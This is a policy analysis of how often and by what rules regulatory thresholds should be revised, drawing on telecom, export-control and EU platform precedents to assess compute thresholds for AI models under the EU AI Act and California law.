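It took five years to settle whether Three, the newest mobile operator, had significant market power (SMP) over calls to its own customers. Ofcom found in 2004 that it did. The Tribunal set the finding aside in November 2005 because Ofcom had not properly considered whether BT, the incumbent, was a big enough buyer of those calls to keep the price down. Ofcom reassessed the question and reached the same conclusion in 2007. The Tribunal agreed in 2008, and the Court of Appeal did so in 2009.

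In another case, a full appeal changed the result. Ofcom decided in 2016 that BT had significant market power in business lines across most of the country and ordered it to rent out unlit fibre to competitors. In November 2017, the Tribunal ruled that Ofcom had defined the market wrongly by grouping lines of every speed together and treating most of the country outside a few areas as a single market. The ruling overturned the order on unlit fibre, and Ofcom had to impose temporary duties while it redid its review.

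By then Parliament had changed the standard for new appeals through the Digital Economy Act 2017. The Tribunal now applies the principles of judicial review, asking whether Ofcom acted lawfully, rationally and fairly. The government thought full appeals encouraged companies to reargue the whole case before a second decision-maker, which was slow and expensive. Several large operators opposed the change. They argued that because Ofcom investigates, decides and sets prices worth hundreds of millions of pounds, an independent body should be able to rule that it got the answer wrong. A few months later, they could cite the BT judgment as a good example.

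It is hard to tell how much difference the reform made. A Court of Appeal judge had said in 2008 that judicial review was flexible enough to take the merits into account, so the two standards may be closer in practice than their wording suggests. In 2022, under the new standard, the Tribunal rejected a challenge by the network builder CityFibre to discounts that Ofcom had allowed BT's network arm to offer. The ruling came less than a year after Ofcom's decision, but the dispute was narrower than the ones over BT and Three.

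For AI, the treatment of new evidence may matter more than the standard of review. In 2011 the Court of Appeal let BT use evidence before the Tribunal that it had not given to Ofcom. A developer with that option could withhold its best test results until the appeal, when the regulator would have little time to check them. The D.C. Circuit is stricter. In 2006 it refused to consider one of the competitors' arguments against the dollar surcharge because nobody had raised it with the FCC. A regulator that depends on developers for its facts needs something like the American rule, which gives them a reason to provide those facts early.

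### American agencies after *Loper Bright*

Much of the FCC's success in 2006 came from the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* doctrine, which no longer exists. When a law was ambiguous, judges had to accept any reasonable interpretation by the agency in charge. The D.C. Circuit considered "impair" ambiguous, so the FCC didn't have to show that its reading was the best one.

In June 2024, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a law means, and they can give weight to an agency's view but need not accept it. In January 2025, a federal appeals court applied that ruling when it rejected the FCC's classification of broadband as a telecommunications service, the legal basis for the agency's net neutrality rules.

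The change affects definitions more than numbers. The Supreme Court recognised that Congress sometimes gives an agency the power to define a term or fill in the details, and a court then checks only that the agency has stayed within that power and reasoned sensibly. The FRONTIER Act, the bill now in Congress, appears to grant this kind of power over its 10^26 threshold. If the Commerce Department moved the threshold to 5 × 10^26 and explained why, courts would probably treat the new number much as they treated the FCC's line counts.

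The department would be more exposed to a court challenge if it changed what the compute threshold measures than if it changed only the number. Suppose the bill passed without saying whether compute used to generate training data counts, and the department decided that it does. A developer could argue that this is a question about what the law means, which judges would decide themselves. Congress could prevent the dispute by adding a sentence that gives the department power over the counting method as well.

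Even so, *Chevron* had never offered much protection. The FCC lost three of its four attempts to define "impair" while the doctrine was in force, mostly because it had stretched the word too far or reasoned badly.

A threshold written into a statute is even harder to overturn. In 1993, in a case about which cable systems needed a local franchise, the Supreme Court held that a legislature has to draw such lines somewhere and doesn't have to support them with evidence. A developer would therefore have little chance of persuading a federal court that California's 10^26 should have been 2 × 10^26. It might do better to challenge the duties that the threshold triggers. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked, on free-speech grounds, parts of a Californian law that made social media companies report on how they moderate content. A similar ruling against SB 53 could remove its publishing duties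 and leave the threshold in place but triggering far fewer requirements.

### European rulings on platforms

EU law also uses thresholds to identify large online platforms, and several companies have challenged their designation. These cases go first to the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts. The court decides questions of law for itself but generally checks complex technical judgements only for obvious errors. A challenged decision stays in force unless a judge suspends it.

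Under the Digital Services Act, a platform with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population, has extra duties to assess and reduce the risks it creates. The Commission designated Amazon's online store in April 2023. Pingen (2025), in *GC*, explains that Amazon had itself reported more than 45 million users. Amazon therefore challenged the law that sets the threshold, arguing among other things that it breached the company's freedom to do business. According to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2026), a German e-commerce association supported Amazon, while Parliament, the Council and a European consumer organisation supported the Commission.

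The General Court dismissed Amazon's case in November 2025 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *DSA*, 2025). It held that legislators had not made an obvious error in treating very large marketplaces as a possible source of systemic risk. Amazon told AFP that it intended to appeal (*EU court confirms Amazon subject to bloc's digital rules*, 2025).

A developer would probably fail as Amazon did if it argued that 10^25 operations is too crude a measure to be lawful, but it would have one argument that Amazon lacked. The platform threshold of 45 million users means much the same today as when the law passed, because it is tied to the population, which hardly changes. The compute threshold, however, covers more ordinary models every year, and the AI Act requires the Commission to amend it when necessary. The longer the Commission waits, the easier it becomes to argue that the threshold no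 longer serves the purpose legislators gave it.

Amazon's case took 31 months from designation to judgment, so it matters a great deal whether the duties apply in the meantime. In September 2023 a judge suspended Amazon's duty to publish a database of its advertisements. In March 2024 a judge of the higher court lifted the suspension, finding that the harm from delaying the law's aims, possibly for years, outweighed the harm to Amazon. In a separate case, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, failed to get any suspension. A developer that challenged a designation would therefore probably have to comply while it waited for a judgment.

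ByteDance's case is the closest parallel to a dispute over an AI company's rebuttal. Under the Digital Markets Act, a company above certain thresholds for size and users is presumed to be a "gatekeeper" with a lasting hold on its market. It can rebut the presumption only with arguments that "manifestly" call it into question, a word the Commission also uses for AI models. ByteDance argued that it was a challenger to Meta and Google, with fairly small revenue in Europe. In July 2024 the General Court accepted the demanding standard and ruled against ByteDance, noting that TikTok had quickly grown to half the size of Facebook. The court found some mistakes in the Commission's reasoning, but none that would have changed the result.

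An AI developer might do a little better in court than ByteDance, which could trail Meta by a wide margin and still be a gatekeeper. The AI Act compares each model with the most advanced ones, so a model that trails them far enough falls outside the legal test.

Zalando, a German online fashion shop, disputed its user count. It had more than 83 million monthly users, but it sold many of the goods itself and argued that only people who saw other sellers' products should count. It estimated that number at about 31 million, based on those sellers' share of its sales. The General Court rejected this argument in September 2025. It held that the Commission could count all the users because Zalando could not show which of them had seen only its own products. By the same logic, a developer that claims part of its compute went on experiments that don't count would need records that separate that compute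 from the rest.

A week later Meta and TikTok won a case about how the Commission estimates their user numbers. Large platforms pay the Commission an annual supervision fee that depends partly on how many users they have. The Commission had set out its estimation method in the individual fee decisions. The General Court annulled those decisions, holding that such an essential method had to be set out in a delegated act. It let their effects continue for up to 12 months so that the Commission could adopt the method in that form.

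This ruling should worry the AI Office more than the others. The Commission put its rules for counting training compute, including the exception for publicly accessible synthetic data, in guidelines that Parliament and the Council had no chance to object to. The AI Act mentions delegated acts on measuring compute, but only for the technical documentation that providers keep. Because the guidelines aren't binding, a developer would normally have to wait for a decision that relied on them, such as a fine, and challenge that. The Commission could reply that it was only interpreting the Act. A delegated act on counting compute would take longer to adopt but would avoid this dispute.

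### Who can sue

Both sides took the FCC to court over leasing because both had money at stake. A dispute over an AI threshold would be more lopsided. Developers newly covered by a lower threshold can sue, but people exposed to more risk by a higher one would first have to convince a court that they have the right to sue. American courts require a specific injury, and EU courts require that the measure concern the person directly, and often individually.

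Even paying telecom customers had trouble getting a court to hear them. In 2004 the D.C. Circuit refused to hear a national association of consumer advocates because it had not shown that it was qualified to represent consumers in court. In 2006 the association submitted a sworn statement about its members, and the judges heard its argument but rejected it.

A regulator that does nothing is also hard to sue. Sweden did win such a case in 2015, when the General Court ruled that the European Commission had broken the law by missing a deadline set in law for rules on chemicals that interfere with hormones. But the AI Act sets no deadline for amending the compute threshold, so even a government would have to prove that a change had become necessary.

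## How often thresholds should be reviewed

A law can fix in advance when officials must reconsider a threshold. The EU's AI Act sets no such date, while California requires recommendations every year and European telecom regulators usually have five years between reviews of a market. Frequent reviews require more staff time and legal fees and make it harder for companies to plan, but the threshold gets further out of date when reviews are infrequent.

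### A model of the review interval

Suppose each review costs C, counting the work of both the regulator and the companies. A fresh threshold does no harm, but it then goes out of date, and the yearly harm grows by k each year until the next review. With a review every T years, the reviews cost C/T a year. The harm climbs from zero to kT over the interval, so it averages kT/2. The total yearly cost is:

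C/T + kT/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which gives:

T = √(2C/k)

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) allows a rough estimate of C for telecom. The average national regulator has about 11 full-time staff on market reviews, at €60,000 each, and the Commission assumes that companies put in twice as much work as regulators do. Together, the regulator and companies in an average country therefore spend about €2 million a year on reviews, or €10 million over a full five-year round. At that cost, five years is the best interval if the harm from outdated decisions grows by €0.8 million each year, and three years is best if it grows by €2.2 million.

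Harm could plausibly grow slowly in a telephone market. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell by 35 percentage points in ten years, so an estimate of that share would have been off by about 17 points after five years.

A compute threshold drifts much faster. Kumar and Manning's forecast implies that about 44 more models will pass the EU's 10^25 line each year in 2027 and 2028. If each of them brought €200,000 a year of pointless compliance work, k would be €8.8 million. With C still at €10 million, the best interval would be 18 months. Reviewing one number should cost less than reviewing a country's telecom markets, and at €2 million the best interval would be about eight months. (The €200,000 and the €2 million are guesses, and the calculation leaves out capable models below the threshold, which would make the interval shorter still.)

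The guesses can be rough. The best interval depends on the square root of k, so a fourfold error in k changes it only by a factor of two, and an interval twice as long as the best one raises the total cost by just 25%. The choice between eight months and a year therefore matters little. A five-year interval, however, would raise the total cost to 1.8 times the minimum with the expensive review and 3.8 times with the cheap one.

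The model also assumes that harm grows steadily. At Epoch AI's growth rate, a threshold meant to follow the largest training runs is too low by a factor of 5 after one year and 125 after three. If harm depends on that factor, most of it occurs in the later years of an interval, which favours shorter intervals. But C is probably too low as well, because staff budgets leave out the burden on developers, who can't easily plan a training run if the threshold may change halfway through it. Frequent reviews also strengthen the ratchet effect.

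### When a decision takes longer than the interval

In the model, the threshold is up to date on the day a review ends. Real regulators work from data they collected earlier, and then the appeals begin. Call the time from collecting the data to the final decision D. The threshold is already D years old when it becomes final, and its average age until the next one replaces it is D + T/2. The yearly cost becomes:

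C/T + k(D + T/2)

The delay before a decision takes effect, D, does not change the best interval between reviews, but it can have more effect than the interval on how old the threshold in force is. Suppose a regulator reviews a threshold every year and each decision takes three years to get through appeals. The threshold in force is then three and a half years old on average. Reviewing twice a year would reduce that age by only three months and double the cost of reviews, while finishing each decision a year sooner would reduce it by a year.

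When D is longer than T, the regulator also has to start a new review before it knows whether the last one will stand, as happened to the FCC with its media ownership rules. Each decision is out of date by the time it becomes final. A two-year delay would leave a threshold meant to follow the largest training runs 25 times too low on its first day.

### Europe's move from three years to five

Until the 2018 telecom code, European regulators had to review each regulated market within three years, though they could ask for an extension of up to three years. The code set the period at five years, with a possible extra year, partly to give companies building new networks more stability. According to the European Commission, only three countries put the code into national law by the December 2020 deadline, and the last did so in August 2024, more than five years after the code was adopted.

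The Commission's evaluation of the code, published in January 2026 with its proposal for a Digital Networks Act, found that the reviews were often less current than the timetable suggests. It cites late reviews in Spain, Malta, Poland and Germany. In some cases, up to three years passed between the analysis of a market and the resulting duties. Regulators in Austria and Germany had used outdated data, and the Commission says such data was sometimes four years old. If a decision based on four-year-old data stands for five years, the data will be nine years old by the end of that period.

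The Commission caused little of this delay. It closed 435 of the 464 cases it had assessed since 2019 within the first month, so most of the time goes on national work, such as gathering data, consulting companies and settling the duties.

Some of this is tolerable in telecom because ducts and lines into homes change slowly, but the largest AI training runs would grow about 600-fold in four years at the current rate.

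JD Supra's *Digital Networks Act And CSA 2.0* points out that the proposed Digital Networks Act keeps the five-year cycle. But the text circulated by the Council of the European Union would require regulators to finish each analysis within one year. In the model's terms, the proposal leaves T unchanged and tries to shorten D, which is sensible if slow decisions are the larger problem. A legal deadline may not be enough, though, since regulators have already missed existing ones.

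### The shrinking list of markets

The Commission also influences national reviews through an EU-wide list of markets that it presumes need regulation. National regulators must review these markets. They can regulate other markets only if they show that barriers to entry are high and lasting, that the market is not becoming competitive, and that competition law can't deal with the problem.

The European Commission's list of telecom markets that may warrant regulation had 18 markets in 2003, 7 in 2007, 4 in 2014 and 2 in 2020. The law only requires the Commission to review the list "regularly", and the gaps between versions have ranged from almost five years to almost seven.

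National regulators can keep regulating a market after the Commission takes it off the list. In 2020 the Commission removed the market for ready-made broadband connections, which competitors collect at a central point in the incumbent's network. BEREC's *Input to the European Commission's consultation on the revision of the Recommendation* (2025) reports that 13 EU regulators still find a company with SMP in at least part of that market. The Commission also removed the markets for connecting incoming calls, because an EU-wide cap was about to limit the price. Five years later, 14 countries still regulated those calls on fixed networks and 11 on mobile networks.

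Part of this is lag, since a regulator that finished a review just before the list changed could wait years for the next one. Another reason, according to BEREC, is that competitors still can't afford to build networks in thinly populated areas. BEREC represents the regulators, who might not want to lose their powers, but several of them have already withdrawn regulation from places where competition arrived. In the market for access to lines into homes, 22 regulators still find SMP, but 11 of them find it only in some areas.

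The Commission began consulting on the next version of the list in June 2025, and the consultancy Frontier Economics thinks the review could remove some or all of the remaining markets. Under the proposed act, the Commission would no longer have to keep a list.

The list lets the Commission change a presumption for the whole EU in one step, while decisions about individual companies follow at different times. Similarly, under the AI Act, the Commission could raise the compute threshold for everyone and still designate individual models below it. The Commission therefore has less need to wait until it is sure of the right number.

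### Two-year reviews in the United States and Mexico

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 gave the FCC a wider review duty than the one on media ownership. In every even-numbered year, it must review all its rules for telecom carriers and repeal or change those that competition has made unnecessary. The D.C. Circuit weakened the duty in 2004 by letting the FCC treat a rule as "necessary" if it still served the public interest.

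Six of these review years passed between 1999, when the FCC adopted its special access test, and 2012, when it suspended the test. The reviews were frequent enough, but a review every two years won't catch a mistake that the reviewer hasn't been asked to look for. Congress had told the FCC to look for rules that were too burdensome, whereas the main complaint about the special access test was that it freed incumbents from price limits too easily.

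In March 2014, Mexico's telecom regulator declared América Móvil, which served more than half the market, to be the "preponderant" carrier. It imposed extra duties on the company and promised to reassess them every two years. It finished the first reassessment in February 2017, nearly three years later, and the second in December 2020, nearly four years after that.

In the first reassessment, the regulator also ordered the company to split off the part of its fixed-line business that sells access to competitors. The split took until March 2020. If the regulator had kept to its timetable, it would have had to judge the new duties before the most important of them had taken effect. Two years was probably too short for remedies of this kind. This objection is weaker for most AI duties, because an AI developer can publish a safety report much faster than a telephone company can split off part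 of its business.

### Export controls on fast computers

The closest precedent in computing is American export controls. From the 1990s, companies needed a licence to sell computers above a certain speed to countries such as China and Russia. The government measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. This was also a crude proxy. GAO's 1998 report *Export Controls* noted that a higher figure meant more raw performance in principle, but did not show how well a machine would do a particular job.

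The government raised the threshold from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994. In January 1996, according to testimony published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2000), it raised the general threshold to 2,000 MTOPS and sorted countries into four tiers by security risk. In the tier that included China and Russia, the threshold was lower for military buyers than for civilian ones until August 2000. The table shows the military threshold and then the single threshold that replaced it.

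| Date | Threshold (MTOPS) | Increase | Time since last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 | – | – |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 3.3 times | 3.5 years |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 1.9 times | 7 months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 2.2 times | 6 months |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 times | 5 months |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times | 12 months |

Over six years the threshold rose 95-fold, a little more than doubling each year on average. Almost all of the increase came in the last two and a half years, after the White House promised in July 1999 to review the levels every six months. It kept to that schedule until President Clinton left office. President Bush's administration raised the threshold once, a year later, and did not change it again until 2006. Computers kept getting faster after 2002, so the pace of revision depended at least as much on who was in office as on the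 technology.

Congress had tried to slow the process down. A defence act passed in November 1997 required exporters to notify the government before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the riskier countries, so that officials could object. The President could raise that level, but only after justifying the change to Congress and waiting 180 days. The wait was about as long as the White House's review cycle, so the notification level announced in February 2000 took effect in August, the same month the President announced the next increase. Later that year, Congress cut the wait to 60 days. The licensing threshold could change faster, and according to GAO the August 2000 increase applied immediately.

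The justifications for raising the threshold were weaker than the timetable. Officials argued each time that fast computers had become too easy to buy for controls to work, but they said little about what a foreign military could do with them. The 1996 increase relied on a Stanford University study. GAO found that the study lacked evidence for its claim that the machines were uncontrollable and had not examined their military uses. In 2000, GAO also testified in *Export Controls* that the government had never clearly stated which security interests the threshold was meant to protect.

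The same complaint followed the next two increases. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) called the January 2001 change inadequately justified, again because officials had not considered all the significant military uses at the new level. The Register (2001) reported from a Senate hearing that officials in the new Bush administration were not convinced by the argument about easy availability. Ten months later, Bush more than doubled the threshold. His report to Congress also focused on availability, and GAO found that it did not fully meet the requirements of the defence act.

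Frequent increases may still have been right. By about 2000, ordinary business computers were passing 2,000 MTOPS, and requiring a licence for each would have protected very little. But the government could measure what was on sale much more easily than it could assess military risk, so it kept measuring the market instead of assessing the risk. An AI regulator could do the same by raising a compute threshold every year in line with the largest training runs, which Epoch AI tracks closely, without finding out what models below the threshold can do.

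Buyers could also link many small computers into one powerful system, as the government acknowledged in its January 2001 report. A limit on the speed of a single machine could not address this clustering, wherever it was set. In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", which counts high-precision floating-point operations and gives ordinary processors a third of the weight of the specialised ones in some supercomputers. The first threshold under the new measure was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, and officials raised it more than tenfold over the following decade.

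The government revised the threshold for 12 years before changing what it measured. Reasoning models and distillation raise the similar question of whether training compute is still the right measure. Regulators could overlook that question for as long if their yearly reviews consider only whether 10^26 is still the right figure.

### Fixed dates and event triggers

Legislators can require a review on a set date or when a certain event occurs. The AI Act's duty to amend the threshold "when necessary" is a loose form of event trigger, and it has not yet produced a change. The FCC's special access test also had no review date of its own, and it lasted 13 years. A set date at least forces officials to say something in public, though in Mexico they did so two years late.

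Fixed review dates have a different weakness, which is that technology can change between reviews. The reinforcement learning techniques that reduced the need for pre-training compute appeared around September 2024. If a regulator on a two-year cycle had finished a review in August 2024, it would not have had to consider them until August 2026.

A good trigger is an event that outsiders can see. Under the proposed Digital Networks Act, for example, regulators would have to review the affected markets before a company switches off its old copper network. A switch-off is easy to see, although the company has some influence over its timing. The proposal also keeps a vaguer trigger from the 2018 code. When a market changes too little to justify a full analysis, the regulator must assess "without delay" whether the existing duties still fit. This leaves the regulator to decide whether the market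 has changed, much like the phrase "when necessary" in the AI Act.

Regulators may rarely use a power to act quickly, even when that power is clear. European telecom regulators can impose temporary measures without first consulting the Commission if competition is in urgent danger. Six regulators have done so since 2020, 11 times in all. This may be because emergencies are rare in telecom, where an incumbent can't do much damage in a few months, and they could be more common in AI.

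Arnold and Bernardo (2025) recommended both methods in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on the draft of California's frontier AI report. They wanted reviews at predictable intervals and an agency with enough staff to make quick updates in between. Predictable dates would address companies' fear of sudden changes. Legislators also worry that an agency will stretch a law beyond its purpose, so Arnold and Bernardo suggested that the law itself limit future updates. They warned that California's bills tend not to provide for updates. The final draft of SB 1047 provided only for an inflation adjustment.

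The telecom and export-control records support combining scheduled reviews with triggered ones, but they also suggest that neither helps much if the decision that follows is slow. If a proceeding takes three years, a trigger only lets it start sooner, by at most the time left until the next scheduled review.

### California's annual cycle

An annual review is about right for a threshold that drifts fivefold a year. In the model, one year is the best interval when k, the harm that drift adds each year, is twice the cost of a review. If the Department of Technology's report costs $500,000, it would be worth writing every year if drift added $1 million of harm annually. Kumar and Manning expect about 28 more models to pass 10^26 each year until the end of 2028, so the harm would be roughly $35,000 per model, which is not much even for light reporting duties.

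The delay after each report is harder to defend. Comments for the first report closed on 1 June 2026, and a change based on it would probably not apply until 1 January 2028. By then the evidence will be 19 months old, and the largest training runs may be about 13 times bigger than when the comments closed. The department's second annual report is also due on 1 January 2028, so the first change would take effect just as officials were recommending the next one.

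With an annual cycle and a 19-month delay, the threshold in force would be about 25 months old on average, even if the legislature acted on every report. With a report every two years, it would be about 31 months old, or six months more. If the Attorney General had kept the power to redefine large developers, that power had covered the compute threshold, and each change had taken six months, the average age with an annual cycle would be 12 months. Legislators kept the annual timetable but removed that power, which would have done more to keep the threshold current.

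Annual reports have an advantage that the averages don't reflect, which is that a legislature that ignores one recommendation gets another a year later instead of two or five years later. California's legislature can also shorten the delay, without giving an official new powers, by passing the bill as an urgency measure. Such a bill needs two-thirds of each house and takes effect as soon as the governor signs it. If the legislature had one ready for signature by June 2027, the new threshold would be based on evidence about 12 months old instead of 19.

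## Designing a revision rule

A threshold that moves by formula can change without a bill or rulemaking, which avoids most of the delay between a review and a new number. But someone still has to choose the formula, and the affected companies will argue about that choice instead of the number. With most other fixes to a revision process, companies likewise argue about how the fix is designed.

### A formula that moves the number

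The simplest formula sets the threshold at a fixed share of the largest known training run. With a share of 20% and a largest run of 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold is 10^26. If someone trains a model with 2.5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26.

The FCC relied on a formula of this kind for its price caps on the access charges that long-distance companies paid to local ones. Each year the cap changed by:

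inflation − X

X was the productivity offset, usually called the X-factor. Telephone companies had been cutting their costs faster than the rest of the economy, and X was meant to pass the difference on to customers. With inflation at 2%, a cap of $100 falls to about $90 after five years if X is 4%, and to about $79 if X is 6.5%.

In 1990 the FCC averaged two studies, one showing productivity growth of 3.5% a year since 1984 and the other 2.1% since 1928. It then added half a point because price caps were supposed to make companies more efficient, which brought the figure to 3.3%. As a safeguard, companies with unusually high profits had to return part of them through lower caps the next year. The FCC expected this to be rare, but by 1993 all seven Bell companies were doing it, which suggested that 3.3% was too low.

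At the first review, the local companies submitted a study that put their productivity growth at 2.3%. MCI, which paid the charges, put it at 5.9%. The FCC reopened an old argument about the 1984 data point, which didn't fit the years after it. Leaving it out raised the post-1984 figure from 3.5% to 5%, and the FCC raised X to 4.0% in 1995. The local companies sued, and in *Bell Atlantic Telephone Companies v. Federal Communications Commission* (1996), the D.C. Circuit accepted that the FCC could reasonably have kept the data point or dropped it, and could change its decision if it explained why.

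In 1997 the FCC raised X to 6.5%, using a new staff study of the years 1986 to 1995. The study's average ranged from 5.2% to 6.1% depending on the starting year. Each tenth of a point was now worth $23 million in access charges, so the choice of starting year could change those charges by about $200 million. The FCC settled on 6.0% and again added half a point.

Both sides went to court. In *United States Telephone Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (1999), the D.C. Circuit rejected every reason the FCC had given for 6.0%:

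- The FCC had played down a low figure for 1986 as improbable without saying what was wrong with it.
- It had relied on a rise since the early 1990s, although the figures had gone up and down before. In 1995 one of the two components of X fell by half while the other nearly tripled. "Where's the trend?" the court asked.
- It had given weight to AT&T's higher estimates after rejecting the parts of AT&T's method that made them higher.

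The FCC had also failed to explain why the extra half point, which dated from the start of price caps, was still the right size. The judges asked for a better explanation but did not say that 6.5% was wrong. They delayed the effect of their ruling until the end of June 2000, according to the FCC's *Order on Remand* (2003).

The companies reached a settlement before the FCC produced that explanation. AT&T, Sprint and four of the five largest local companies proposed a joint plan in July 1999 and revised it in March 2000, and the FCC (2000) adopted it that May. X stayed at 6.5%, but the FCC said that X no longer measured productivity and only set how quickly per-minute charges would fall to agreed targets, such as 0.55 cents for the Bell companies. Once a company reached its target, X would equal inflation and the cap would stop moving. Consumer advocates sued, and in 2001 Judge Garza, writing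 for the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld most of the plan but sent X back to the FCC again. The FCC gave new reasons for 6.5% in July 2003.

With the formula, the FCC no longer had to argue over prices every year, but the companies argued over X for 13 years instead. X had started as a measurement, and they eventually negotiated it as part of a deal.

A compute formula would probably lead to similar disputes over the share, since 10% of a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run gives a threshold of 5 × 10^25 and 20% gives 10^26. Outliers like the 1984 data point would also be a problem, because a single unusually large run would raise the threshold for everyone. Using the second-ranked developer's largest run would reduce this problem. Training compute is easier to measure than productivity, though, because developers count it, whereas the FCC had to infer productivity from accounts and price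 indices.

A formula based on the largest runs can only follow the frontier. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes an index of "effective compute" that would follow a fixed level of capability, much like an adjustment for inflation. A law might set the threshold at 10^25 operations at 2023 levels of efficiency, and the actual number of operations would fall as algorithms improved. But there is no agreed way to calculate the index, which depends on the choice of performance test, and it would ignore improvements in defences. In 1997 the FCC could not justify its choice of a figure within a range of about one percentage point, and estimates of algorithmic progress vary far more widely than that.

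The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047, quoted in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, avoided the calculation by using a comparison. It also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That standard stays at the 2024 level, so cheaper and cheaper models would meet it, whereas the EU's standard rises with the frontier. Legislators who write a relative definition therefore have to decide whether to follow the frontier or a fixed level of danger, a decision they can avoid by setting a numerical threshold.

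### A presumption with few ways out

Under a bright-line presumption, a developer whose model passes the threshold must meet the duties unless it proves one of a few listed facts. This suits a regulator that knows less than the companies do, and the FCC's line-count test showed that courts will accept an imperfect threshold if the regulator explains it. The EU's presumption is hard to rebut, but the grounds for rebuttal are broad, since a developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk at all.

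A narrower law might accept only proof that the developer had miscounted its compute, that the model had gone out of use, or that it closely resembled a model officials had already examined. The Institute for Law & AI points to a parallel in generic drugs, which get a lighter review in the United States if the manufacturer shows they are similar enough to an approved drug. Developers would argue about what counts as similar, but officials can check a comparison with a known model more easily than a claim that a model is safe.

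Another possible ground, which Arnold and Bernardo suggest, is that a model has been in use for months without materially contributing to a particular risk. That works for frequent harms but is weak for rare ones, because a model with a 2% chance each year of contributing to a disaster has a 99% chance of not doing so in its first six months.

### Who decides, and who must answer

A definition written by a legislature is hard to challenge in court and slow to change. An agency can act faster, but *Legal Considerations* puts the usual American procedure of notice and public comment at several months to several years, and White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several months. Congress could let an agency put an interim rule into force and take comments afterwards, but companies would then have to comply with the rule before commenters could point out any mistakes.

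The agency's power also has to be wide enough to replace the threshold's measure as well as change its number, as Bommasani and colleagues want. Arnold and Bernardo describe the final SB 1047 as having no way to update its definition except for inflation, but the text quoted in *Legal Considerations* would have let a state agency set new compute thresholds from January 2027. That agency could not have replaced compute with another measure or changed the test's other requirement, a training cost above $100 million.

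If a federal law gave an agency very broad power over the definition, American courts could apply the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress for agency decisions of great economic or political significance. Congress could reduce this risk by listing the measures the agency may use, such as compute, test results and research spending.

An expert panel could make it harder for an agency or legislature to do nothing. The law could require the agency or a legislative committee to accept the panel's recommendation within 60 days or publish its reasons for refusing. California's legislature can ignore the yearly advice it receives without explaining why. A duty to respond would make developers care much more about who sits on the panel, and many of the people who know frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them.

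### Limits on each change

Arnold and Bernardo would put a purpose clause in the law to limit what later updates can cover. The clause might limit them to the most advanced models in some field and models that substantially increase a named risk. It might also require the agency making the updates to exclude models it confidently believes pose little danger. Arnold and Bernardo would also have the law name that agency and specify the evidence and public comments it must consider. Developers could still sue over whether an update fitted the purpose, so a vague clause might cause more disputes than it prevented.

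A law could also limit the size of each change. If the threshold may move by no more than a factor of three in a year, a developer facing a threshold of 10^26 knows that next year's threshold will be between about 3.3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26. But the limit allows only a 27-fold rise over three years, while a threshold meant to follow the largest runs would need to rise 125-fold.

When the FCC found that X had been too low, it had to decide how much of the past error to correct. Suppose X is 1% for three years, which takes a cap of 100 down to about 97, and the FCC then decides that it should have been 2%. Correcting all three years brings the cap down to about 94, while correcting only one brings it to about 96. The FCC made a full correction in 1995, but in 1997 it went back only one year, although MCI wanted it to go back to 1991. The FCC argued that repeated backdating would discourage companies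 from cutting costs, which is the ratchet effect again, and the court agreed. AI developers have less reason to fear a catch-up that raises the threshold, which frees them from duties, than one that lowers it.

Advance notice gives companies time to prepare, but also time to avoid the change. If a regulator announces in July that the threshold will drop from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 in January, a developer with a finished model at 7 × 10^25 has a good reason to release it in December. The regulator could prevent this by applying the lower threshold to models already on the market, but the notice would then protect developers less.

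### What happens if nobody acts

The simplest default is to keep the old threshold, as California and the EU do. SB 1047 would also have kept it until the agency adopted a new one.

Under a second kind of default, the threshold moves by formula unless officials choose a different number and explain why. The threshold then stays current even if officials delay. But if the formula tracks the largest training runs, inaction exempts more models every year, including dangerous ones. This default therefore suits a law meant to monitor the most advanced models better than one meant to keep a particular capability from people who would misuse it.

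The duties could also lapse unless someone renews them. An expiry date forces legislators to review an old law, but it rewards regulated companies for stalling. If 12 developers each spend $5 million a year on compliance, a year of deadlock saves them $60 million in total. Verizon won its relief through a similar default, when a tied vote let a deadline pass.

The FCC's 2000 settlement ran for five years, and the FCC's *Applications, hearings, determinations, etc* confirms that it expired while the agency was still gathering evidence about what should follow. The settlement was at least sensible in that the cap stopped changing once a company reached its target.

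### Proof on the way in and on the way out

Suppose keeping a harmless model under the rules costs $1 million a year, while leaving a dangerous one outside them causes $100 million of expected harm. Then it is worth covering any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. Hardly anyone can prove whether the chance is 0.5% or 2%, so whoever has the burden of proof will usually lose.

A regulator can rely on a compute threshold to cover models above it, but has to make the case for covering a model below it. Arnold and Bernardo would perhaps make that case harder for open-source models, whose files anyone can download. These might be exempt until the regulator showed that they materially increased a specific risk and that lighter measures would not be enough. *The role of compute thresholds* suggests that such models may need a lower threshold for some requirements, because others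 can train them further and nobody can withdraw them. A lower threshold seems better justified for severe hazards, since the files will have spread by the time a regulator has its proof. The exemption is more reasonable when the alternative is heavy duties on a university laboratory.

There are two reasons to make leaving the class harder than entering it. The first is that a gap between the entry and exit thresholds keeps models near the line from moving in and out whenever someone corrects an estimate. Suppose a model enters at 20% of the largest training run's compute and leaves at 10%, and the largest run grows fivefold a year. A model that starts at 40% falls to 20% after about five months and to 10% after about ten, so the gap adds about five months of duties. The second reason is that falling behind the frontier does not make a model less dangerous. The rule could therefore require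 a developer to show with test results that its old model lacks the abilities the law is meant to address.

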